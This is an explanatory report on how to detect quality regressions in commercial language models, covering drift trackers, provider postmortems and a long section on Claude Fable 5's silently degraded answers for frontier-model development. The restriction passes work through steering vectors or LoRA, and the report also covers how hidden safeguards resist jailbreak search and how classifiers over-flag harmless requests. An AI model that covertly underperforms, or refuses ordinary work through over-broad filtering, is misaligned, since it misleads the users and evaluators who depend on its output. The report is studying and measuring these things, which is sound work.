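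AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes an hourly canary of two programming exercises, each attempted twice. The tracker compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the previous week, and raises an alarm if the score has fallen by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports that, in a trial on past records, the canary caught all 22 artificial score drops from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours.

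An earlier version of the canary raised an alarm after any 10% fall in the daily average, without a significance test, and cut answers off at 500 tokens. In September 2026 the tracker retracted all 446 incidents that this version had reported.

Even well-designed canary tasks can miss regressions in areas they don't test. Two programming exercises can reveal that a model has collapsed or that a service is broken, but they would not detect a loss of ability in medicine or law. A firm that uses canaries should include at least one for each type of task it cares about.

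### Public trackers

AI Stupid Level has tested commercial models since August 2025. Subscriptions, data licences and investment fund the work. Every four hours, each model attempts seven coding tasks, seven times each. Once a day, most models also complete four long working sessions and nine tasks that use software tools. Each of these three suites has its own CUSUM-type change detector.

The tracker tested its standard detector by adding artificial drops to a stable series of scores. The table shows how often the detector found a drop within 30 days, and the median delay.

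| Day-to-day spread | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | none in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | one in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | one in about 180 days |

The tracker's results are much easier to interpret because it publishes figures like these, which few trackers do. On 8 November 2026, all 75 detectors were active and none had fired. This is fair evidence that none of the 25 models had a lasting drop of 5 points or more on these suites in the preceding weeks. It provides little evidence about other subjects, because most of the tasks involve software.

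The older record is much less useful. Besides the 446 canary incidents, AI Stupid Level retracted 46 others, which came from a series that had mixed suites with different scales. Of the 1,635 incidents and change points still on record, 1,145 come from the same series.

The tracker's own software has also distorted results. Until 23 September 2026, it returned tool output to the models as ordinary chat text, and some models called the tool again as if it had never run. The tracker also leaves refused tasks out of the score and notes how many it graded, for example five out of seven. Someone who reads only the score would not notice that a provider had blocked a subject.

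Other trackers run their tests through Claude Code instead of calling the model directly. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that uses 50 tasks a day from SWE-bench Pro, a public set of software tasks. The tracker reports a change as significant if it exceeds 13.8 points in a day, 4.8 points in a week or 2.3 points over 28 days. It would flag a real drop equal to one of these thresholds only about half the time. A drop would have to be about 20 points in a day or 7 in a week to be detected 80% of the time, so the daily results can reliably reveal only very large drops.

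Testing through Claude Code captures what its users experience, but an update to the tool looks the same as a change in the model. A tracker could separate the two by running one series with a frozen version of the tool and another with the latest version. Even then, a tracker that starts a fresh session for each test cannot detect faults like the one in idle Claude Code sessions.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude models on 50 graduate-level science questions twice a day. Its operators removed 27 results from the record, some of which could have looked like a drop in ability. Six came from runs with a different number of questions, and the other 21 came from runs that hit a usage limit or partly failed.

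In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown tested coding tools from two companies on SWE-bench Pro. Testing both provides a simple control, because if they get worse on the same day, the most likely cause is the tracker.

The number of alarms is a poor measure of how often services get worse. AgentStatus, which monitors AI agents, recorded 1,540,508 "drift events" in 30 days, but says that one long fault can produce dozens or hundreds of them. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* warns that people stop paying attention after many false alarms.

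### What a handful of prompts can show

Many people have a favourite test for new models. The programmer Simon Willison asks for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick asks for pictures of an otter on an aeroplane. Such tests make progress visible, but each covers only one skill, and developers may have seen the famous ones. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini built a larger test set of about 100 tasks, taken from past conversations with language models, with programs that check the answers.

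*3 canary prompts caught my model drifting* describes a user who reran three saved prompts and found that one answer no longer included a warning it had always contained. The user admits this might be noise. If each answer has a 15% chance of being noticeably worse than usual, there is a 39% chance that at least one of three will be worse.

Repetition would make this test much stronger. If the old version gave the warning in 10 of 10 attempts and the new version in 4 of 10, the p-value would be about 0.005. That would be good evidence that this one behaviour had changed, and a reason to test similar prompts, but it would not show that the model had become worse at the whole type of task.

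User communities can test areas that general benchmarks neglect. The Ruby on Rails web framework project (2026) checks whether models know the framework's less familiar functions. Claude Fable 5.1 used the right function unprompted in 26 of 63 runs (41%), compared with a previous best of 35%. The difference is four runs and could easily be chance. On the project's main test, the same model completed about 95% of tasks in preliminary runs, but the developers say it "got unlucky in the official run".

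### Complaints as evidence

Users try far more kinds of task than any test set contains, so their complaints can reveal regressions that nobody thought to test for. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that real faults had caused two months of complaints about Claude Code. One fault, which affected idle sessions, had gone unnoticed in code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic then needed more than a week to confirm its cause, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made the fault hard to reproduce.

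But complaints have no control group. People get used to what impressed them at first and begin to notice the mistakes. They also try harder tasks, and their software projects grow more complicated. A popular post about a decline can lead others to blame the model for an ordinary bad answer. Providers have little reason to report complaints that turned out to be unfounded, so the confirmed cases do not show how often complaints are right.

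Usage logs are better evidence of a regression than users' impressions. The blog rentierdigital reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions three weeks before Anthropic explained the faults. Such an analysis can show in detail what changed and when, but it can't fully distinguish a worse model from harder tasks, because the tasks in a working log never repeat exactly.

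Fixed tasks remove that problem. The developer behind *I Almost Cancelled Claude* had run the same programming cases since March and checked those results after reading a long thread of complaints. Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-4 also checked users' suspicions and found changed behaviour but little evidence of lost ability.

A more systematic study could compare daily complaint counts with daily scores on a fixed test, and see whether complaints rise more often after real drops than at other times. It would need to measure complaints as a share of active users, since a growing product gets more complaints even if its quality is constant.

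### How a private test set ages

A private test set is no longer entirely private once a firm uses it, because every run sends the questions to the model's provider. Whether the provider may keep them or train on them depends on the contract. The answers stay with the firm, but a provider that has the questions can produce its own answers. A canary string does not help, because the firm would have to include it in the prompts, and the provider could then recognise the test.

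Leaked test questions can hide a regression. Suppose a new version's true accuracy on a type of task has fallen from 80% to 71%. If it has memorised the answers to 31% of the test questions, it will still score 80%. The firm can check for leakage by comparing scores on questions it has used for a long time with scores on similar questions it has never sent to any provider. If newer versions improve only on the used questions, those questions have probably leaked.

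Trackers face this problem more than firms do, because providers have a reason to look good on them. AI Stupid Level says it made its tasks private because providers had optimised their models for them. Its *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) acknowledges that none of its precautions rules out leakage or recognition by a provider. Public tests become less reliable over time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark, which the company had published 18 months earlier, because it was increasingly contaminated.

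Test sets also become too easy. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among researchers, one speaker says that even very carefully built tests approach saturation within a year or two. In September 2026, AI Stupid Level retired eight tasks that models passed 99% to 100% of the time.

This makes sense for a ranking, but an easy question can still reveal a regression. If both versions normally get 99% of the questions right, few answers flip by chance, and the firm with 200 questions per type could detect a drop of about 7 points instead of 9. But a weaker model may pass the easy questions too, in which case a provider could send the firm's requests to that model without changing the score. A firm should keep some easy questions and add ones that a cheaper model fails.

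A firm's work also changes, so a test set from last year may contain no examples of what its staff do now. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that people should maintain benchmarks like software, continually adding, removing and correcting tasks. After each change, new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. To link the old and new scores, the firm can run the current model on both versions of the set before it retires any questions.

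### Pooling results across users

Users with small test sets can learn more by pooling their results. Suppose 20 law firms each have 50 questions, and a new version flips 16% of the answers. A single firm might see 5 negative flips and 3 positive ones, which has a p-value of 0.36. If all 20 firms combined find 96 negative and 64 positive flips, the p-value is about 0.007. Each firm needs to share only its counts of negative and positive flips per slice, so its questions and its clients' data remain private.

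If firms share their numbers only after noticing a decline, the combined results will show a loss even when there is none. Before the new version comes out, they should agree to report whatever they find. They also need to record their settings and check that any loss does not come from one or two firms whose software handles the new version badly.

Existing projects collect users' impressions more often than measurements. AI Productivity's *New Site Tracks Whether Claude Code and GitHub Copilot Are Getting Worse* describes a website that gathers users' reports of declining quality. Such a site may show when many people began to notice a problem, but not how many users didn't have one.

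A shared measuring tool would make results easier to combine. Clauday's *CC-Canary is what should come with every agent product* describes a program that looks for signs of decline on a user's own machine and labels each day as stable, a suspected regression or a confirmed regression. But it reduces each day to one composite score, so it could miss a loss in a single type of task. AI Stupid Level lets users run its tests with their own accounts. If a provider gave the tracker better service than it gave ordinary customers, those users' scores would be lower than the published ones.

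## Regressions that providers later explained

When a provider explains the cause of a decline, outsiders can check what the earlier complaints, logs and test scores had shown. Anthropic has published two such detailed accounts, in September 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI published one about its programming tool Codex in October 2025. The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are much less well documented.

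### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

In August 2025, users of several Claude models began reporting worse answers. By the end of the month, developers were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The scores published at each model's launch could not show a decline, because they were measured before the problems began.

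Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in its serving system. The dates come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and from the company's own status record, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025):

- From 5 August to 4 September, an error connected with the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The problem grew from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
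- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused errors in the generation of tokens, which put odd characters or broken code into some answers. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip, contained a hidden bug. It interfered with the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, so the system chose poor continuations more often than it should have. This affected Haiku 3.5 from late August, for somewhere between ten days and two weeks.

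These faults affected particular models, hardware and dates rather than particular subjects, so the same question could get a normal answer from one server and a degraded one from another.

Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the regression would have been hard to see in a test score. If misrouting made a request 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average score would have dropped by 3.2 points. If 16% of answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, a paired test would need about 970 questions to detect that drop 80% of the time, and the evaluator would have had to ask them all within that hour.

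Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline too. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result gives full credit when the model makes an error and then fixes it, but a user watching the run sees the error and waits for the fix. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

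InfoQ reports one reader's criticism that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests (small automatic checks of a single component) and was planning to rely even more on evaluations. The criticism is fair for the compiler fault at least, because a direct check of the token-picking step can compare its output with an exact calculation and reveal a mismatch without hundreds of questions.

According to *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic had already reported a problem with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. The dates of that problem fit those of the corrupted output. On 9 September Anthropic confirmed two more faults, which had begun 35 and 14 days earlier, and on 17 September it published the full account. Users were right that Claude had got worse, but if Anthropic's account is correct, those who suspected throttling were wrong. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial of throttling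 or the 16% figure.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints of spring 2026 came from three changes to the Claude Code product, not from problems with the servers behind it. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort (4 March to 7 April), introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning in idle sessions (26 March to 10 April), and told the model to keep its messages short (16 to 20 April).

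InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported widely different symptoms. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

The API was unaffected, so a benchmark that called the models through it would have shown no change. A tracker that worked through Claude Code could have detected the regression but was unlikely to. Marginlab's tracker ran 50 tasks a day. If the length instruction lowered its scores by 3 points, about as much as on Anthropic's own test, four days of results would have revealed the drop only about 13% of the time.

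Anyone with a usage log could have detected the idle-session fault without judging any answers, because usage per turn jumped after a long pause. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Each of these requests also missed the cache, a store of already processed text that makes follow-up requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

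Anthropic did not publish how much the lost reasoning lowered the quality of Claude Code's work. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests that such an effect can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on a set of puzzles, with a sixth of the output tokens, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and use compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. But the experiment changed both settings at once and tested puzzles rather than programming, so it does not show how large the effect was in Claude Code.

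The best outside evidence was Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code session logs. It covered 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool uses, and pointed to shallower reasoning, more backtracking and more tasks abandoned early, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. A lower effort setting would produce shallower reasoning, and the fault in idle sessions could explain much of the backtracking. Laurenzo published the analysis before the length instruction existed, so it is evidence only about the first two changes. It described the symptoms well, but the wider suspicion that Anthropic had weakened the model itself was wrong.

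Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its employees often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. A change in how the tool displayed reasoning also suppressed the idle-session fault in most command-line sessions, including those in which engineers tested public builds. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build, and that it will run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the hidden instructions. It also reran its automatic code review on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

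Anthropic introduced the length instruction on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who compared the new model with Opus 4.6 results from the week before would have attributed the combined effect of the instruction and the new model to the model alone. Rerunning Opus 4.6 after 16 April would have separated the two effects, because the instruction applied to that model as well. None of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April, so new problems from those days need another explanation. The number of complaints in that period would be a useful measure of how many arise when no known fault is present.

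In the same account, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is hard to reconcile with the effort setting, which was a deliberate trade-off, unless "models" excludes the product around them. Anthropic later added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default.

### Codex complaints with no single cause

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around the launch of its GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's main product metrics and its employees' own use showed nothing wrong, but the company had a group of engineers investigate full time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo (OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux) and the Codex team, reports several small faults and some changes in how people used the tool, but no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

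OpenAI reached this result by searching more narrowly than an overall metric allows. A new feedback command let it trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and staff were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also ran tests separately on each type of hardware and trained statistical models to predict from request details whether users would keep using Codex. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed.

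Another fault was in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. It made the model switch languages mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. Tibo and the team estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected session had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by less than 0.25 percentage points, and the fault would have appeared about once every eight days in a tracker that runs 50 tasks a day. A simple program that flags text in an unexpected language would have found it much sooner.

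Some of the decline came from changes in how people used the model. More sessions were running long enough to need compaction, and tests confirmed that results got worse with more compactions in a session. Users were also connecting more outside tools. When the average session becomes harder, an unchanged model can produce worse results for the average user. The team also ruled out several other possible causes. It compared the exact tokens sent to the model across months of software versions and found two extra line breaks, which had no effect on performance. Two months of changes to the hidden instructions had not hurt performance either.

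OpenAI had an incentive to find no large fault, and nobody outside the company repeated the tests. But the account is valuable because it reports negative results, which providers seldom publish after complaints.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

The first complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol were about cost. After the launch, some users found that its highest reasoning setting used up their allowances very quickly. Sottiaux admitted that "we didn't get everything quite right" and said the most expensive settings had been too easy to select, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch*.

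On 12 July, Sottiaux announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board", so the same work would use less of a subscription, and promised to quantify the effect. Lowering the reasoning effort would do this, but so would cheaper processing. Sottiaux did not mention reasoning effort in the update that Willison (2026) quotes, so the update does not establish that OpenAI lowered it, even temporarily.

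Users could have tested for such a cut by counting output tokens, where the service reports them. Suppose the number of output tokens for a given prompt typically varies by 30% between runs. Running 50 prompts once before the change and once after would measure the average change with a standard error of about 6%, so a 20% cut would stand out. Users would still have to test the answers to find out whether they had got worse, because token counts only show that the model was writing less.

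A different change from the same days is better documented. OpenAI reduced Sol's context window in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, which developers noticed in a public code update. A user who asked for the larger window back wrote that Sottiaux had explained the change on 13 July, saying that the larger window counted more usage against subscriptions than intended and that OpenAI would work to restore it. Users were still asking for it in early August. Some who worked with long documents reported that Codex now lost track of earlier requirements.

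Those reports are impressions, but the mechanism is plausible. A smaller window forces earlier compaction, and the Codex team had already found that repeated compaction does harm. The people at risk were those with the longest sessions, but a benchmark of short tasks would give the same score before and after the change because it would never fill either window.

### Average use and the long tail

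Sottiaux also said on 29 July that, before the launch, the team had concentrated on average and median usage and had missed cases in which usage was far higher. Xu and Wu cite this as a practical consequence of relying on aggregate scores. But the statement was about how fast people used up their allowances, and it is not evidence that any answer got worse.

The statement is still a good example of the same arithmetic, but Xu and Wu's data are a better one. On their instruction-following test, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while the mean rose by 36% and the 95th percentile, which one in twenty requests exceed, rose by 68%. Someone who watched only the median would have expected a small increase in cost. On the graduate-level questions, all three figures fell.

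The increase could be larger still for the heaviest users. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, Schmalbach compared two 14-day periods of work in Codex at the extra-high effort setting. The number of sessions barely changed, from 1,667 to 1,715, but the average session grew from 7.3 million tokens to 16.5 million. The tasks differed between the periods, so the model may not account for all of the increase.

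### GPT-6 Astra's revised scores

The change reporters documented for GPT-6 Astra was to its published scores. OpenAI announced the model on 3 September 2026 and by the following evening had changed several benchmark results in the announcement, raising some of them, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

A provider can change a published score without changing the model, by correcting a mistake, rerunning a test with other settings or marking the answers differently. The revisions therefore don't show that the model had changed. They also don't help decide whether any complaint about Astra's answers was justified, which would take answers to the same questions from the same endpoint on two dates. An evaluator who uses a provider's launch scores as a baseline should save a dated copy, because a gap between those scores and a later test may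 come from a revision to the published scores.

### From onset to explanation

For the six Anthropic faults, the dates are precise enough to calculate how long each one lasted and how long users waited for the full account:

| Fault | Requests affected | Days active | Days from onset to full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, 2025 | Sonnet 4, 16% in the worst hour | 30 | 43 |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | Some for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 3 to 8 | 23 |
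| Compiler fault, 2025 | Some for Haiku 3.5 | 10 to 14 | 22 |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | Claude Code sessions left on the default | 34 | 50 |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour idle | 15 | 28 |
| Length instruction, 2026 | Claude Code sessions with three models | 4 | 7 |

Unlike the other changes, Anthropic announced the effort setting at the time, and it took 34 days to decide that the setting had been a mistake. In every case, providers published the full explanation after the fault was gone, when only people with stored answers could check it.

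Of the cases in the table, Anthropic published the share of requests affected only for the misrouting. Its 2026 account gives no such figures, so it is impossible to calculate how much the average Claude Code user lost, or how many more questions a tracker would have needed to detect the loss.

An outside monitor running a daily CUSUM that takes ten days to detect a 4-point loss could have caught the misrouting, the effort setting and the lost reasoning while they were still active, provided the test reached the affected sessions and the loss was that large. The length instruction would usually have been removed before the alarm.

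### The cases that drop out

A regression gets a published explanation only if someone notices it, the provider investigates, the engineers find a cause and the company publishes it. If each step happened half the time, one regression in sixteen would be explained, and the six Anthropic faults would imply about 96 regressions in total. At a rate of 90% per step, the total would be about nine. Nobody knows the real rates, so nobody can tell from the published accounts how often services get worse.

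The regressions that providers explain are not a typical sample. A month-long fault that affects programmers, who keep logs and complain in public, is much more likely to lead to an investigation than a three-day drop in Tamil performance. Engineers also tend to find small faults when they are already looking for something bigger, as with the language switching in Codex. Some providers decline to explain, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they asked.

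Some allegations remain unresolved. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, participants alleged that a small model, GPT-5.5 mini, had answered when they had selected GPT-5.6 Sol, while the interface still displayed Sol. One participant cited a data field that identified the smaller model, which is better evidence than an impression of poor answers. Another said that in Codex the server returns no such information. A labelling error, an accidental fallback or a deliberate one could each explain the reported mismatch, and users cannot tell which occurred without OpenAI's routing records.

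## A deliberate hidden limit: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Users who suspect a provider of secretly weakening a model can seldom prove it, but in this case the provider disclosed the limit itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. On page 13 of the 319-page card, Anthropic wrote that it would make the model less effective at one kind of work without telling the affected users.

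### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners. Fable 5, the public form, has the same weights and more safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The announcement said classifiers would screen requests to Fable in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Flagged requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

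A fourth area appeared only in the system card. It was "frontier LLM development", the building of the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining, systems for training a model across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a commentary from the day after the release, quotes the passage in full. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as these:

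- Prompt modification changes the user's request, or adds instructions to it, before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors are fixed patterns of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, as LoRA does, which the provider can switch on for flagged requests only.

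Anthropic did not say which of these it used or how much worse the answers would be. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and expected little other effect on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict people who ignored the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had national security concerns and did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. A heading in the revised system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", so commercial interest probably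 played a part too. These are reasons to restrict the work, but they don't explain why the restriction had to be invisible.

### The reversal

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about biology did. Programs calling the model directly would get a refusal with a reason. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

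Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the edits in a changelog, though the cover is still dated 9 June. The section on new safeguards now describes the visible fallback and no longer gives the estimate of affected traffic. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards, but kept a discussion of what those safeguards might mean for the model's welfare. The original passage can still be read in quotations, including those in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* and on Willison's weblog.

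The silent limit could have affected the public for at most three days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. When Fable returned on 1 July, the visible fallback was in place. The public had learned of the hidden limit from the system card rather than from a test.

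### The argument for hiding it

An attacker who sees a refusal knows that a classifier has flagged the request, and can reword it until the refusal disappears. To withstand this, the classifier has to flag many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

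Hiding a safeguard does make it harder to attack. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique from the UK's AI Security Institute that improves a prompt step by step according to whether a classifier flags it. A slightly worse answer gives this search almost no feedback. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives after the reversal. One reader of the same commentary reported that Fable had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Such reports are anecdotal, and Anthropic's visible classifiers were already producing false positives before the reversal. On 10 June, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

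But if silent safeguards protect better, it is odd that Anthropic did not also use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the possible harm is more direct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this question, and Anthropic did not answer it in its apology.

Readers of that commentary also disagreed about whether a determined competitor would notice an undisclosed limit. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours. Another doubted this, because a developer who has never seen the unrestricted model do AI research cannot easily recognise a weakened version. The second reader's argument is stronger for casual use. But a large AI company has expert staff, its own strong models for comparison and many realistic tasks, so it is better placed than a university group to find the limit. Keeping the limit secret would therefore tend to protect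 least against the competitors with the most resources.

### Failure or restriction?

The reversal answered only some of the critics' objections. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told followers that the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely.

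Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had destroyed more trust than a restriction on access would have. After the change, Lambert could test Fable in everyday work and know whether a restriction applied.

A simple calculation shows what users lose when they cannot know. Suppose a team works on machine learning, that Fable fails 20% of its ordinary requests, and that it fails 50% of those it answers under the hidden limit. The chance that the limit applied to a given failed request is:

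share flagged × 0.5 / (share flagged × 0.5 + share not flagged × 0.2)

The chance is about 2.5% if the classifier flags 1% of the team's requests and 52% if it flags 30%. The team cannot tell what its own rate is, and Anthropic's figure of 0.03% does not help because it is an average over all customers. An evaluator has the same problem. If Fable fails to speed up a training program, the cause might be the model's ability or the restriction, so publishing the result as a measure of ability could mislead readers.

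This uncertainty affects many more people than the limit itself does. Much AI safety research involves training or altering language models, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that colleagues in the field could not tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so many were reluctant to use Fable.

Hiding the limit from users also removes a check on the classifier. Users who see a mistaken refusal can complain, and such complaints helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more accurate. If they see only a mediocre answer, they can't tell that the classifier affected it. Anthropic could then widen the limit from 0.03% of traffic to 0.3%, by accident or on purpose, and the extra failures would look like an ordinary decline in quality. The reader whose request about the machine-learning paper went to Opus 4.8 thought the work was good and would not have noticed the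 switch without being told.

In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the policy, though not the individual cases. An undisclosed limit would have been harder to find because nobody would have known which subject to test. But Anthropic put the disclosure deep in a long document, while the announcement listed the other restricted areas and promised to notify users, so a customer who read only the announcement would have been misled.

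### What a random sample would show

Anthropic's estimate makes it possible to calculate how unlikely an outsider would have been to run into the limit by chance. If 0.03% of requests are affected, the chance that a random sample of n requests contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ:

| Requests in the sample | Chance of at least one affected request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 59% |
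| 10,000 | 95% |

A sample of 10,000 requests would typically contain only about three affected ones, and three bad answers among thousands would not prove that a limit exists. Even if every affected request failed, the overall success rate would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points. If an evaluator had an unrestricted version for comparison and 16% of answers flipped between the two, a paired test would need about 11 million requests to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop.

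Fable was a new model that launched with the limit in place, so a monitor that tracks changes over time would have had no unrestricted period to use as a baseline. Neutral monitoring prompts would not have helped either, because the classifier would not have flagged them.

Surveying customers would be nearly as inefficient as sampling requests. If fewer than one organisation in 1,000 is affected, a random survey would need at least 3,000 organisations for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Within an affected organisation, however, the limit could apply to many requests. If 0.1% of organisations account for all the affected requests and send an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected, and a sample of ten would have a 97% chance of including an affected one. If they send ten times the average, only 3% of their requests would be affected.

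These figures all rest on an estimate that Anthropic published at launch and nobody outside the company could check. They still show that evaluators should look for the limit in the kind of work those organisations do.

### A test aimed at the restricted work

The evaluator would start with tasks from the three areas that Anthropic named. For example, the model could fix a bug in code that splits training across many machines, or speed up a calculation on a machine-learning chip. A program should be able to score each result, because the limit might produce answers that look competent but run slowly or contain a subtle mistake.

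A low score on these tasks would not be enough to show a hidden limit, since they are difficult for any model. Each task therefore needs a matched control that requires similar skills for another purpose. The control for the distributed training code could be code for a weather simulation that also runs on many machines. Experts should check that the tasks in each pair are about equally hard, and the evaluator should finalize the pairs before running them.

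Mythos 5 would be the best reference because it has the same weights. If the training task is simply harder than the weather task, both models should do worse on it. The effect of the limit is the part of the gap that appears only in Fable and only on the restricted work:

extra loss = (Fable − Mythos on restricted tasks) − (Fable − Mythos on controls)

Invented results might look like this:

| | Restricted tasks | Matched controls |
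|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 70% | 72% |
| Fable 5 | 49% | 71% |

The extra loss is (70 − 49) − (72 − 71), or 20 points. If about 21% of answers flip between the two models for ordinary reasons, 65 pairs of tasks are enough to detect a loss of this size 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. Each model attempts all 130 tasks once, for a total of 260 runs.

The number of pairs needed rises quickly if the classifier misses many of the test tasks. If it flags only 30% of them, a 20-point loss on the flagged tasks becomes an average loss of 6 points across all the test tasks, and the test needs about 720 pairs. The evaluator could reduce this number by writing requests as a developer of frontier models would, with realistic code and a clearly stated purpose.

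Anthropic's results show that comparing the two forms can reveal a restriction. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the work to that model. Anthropic still releases its top model in two forms, now Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026), so the same comparison is possible for later versions.

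Only Anthropic's chosen partners could run this test, however, and they would have to confirm that Mythos 5 did not have the same hidden limit. If it did, both models would show the same loss and the test would find no difference. They would also have to use the same settings for both models and exclude any run with a visible fallback, because the cybersecurity classifier might flag code for large computer systems.

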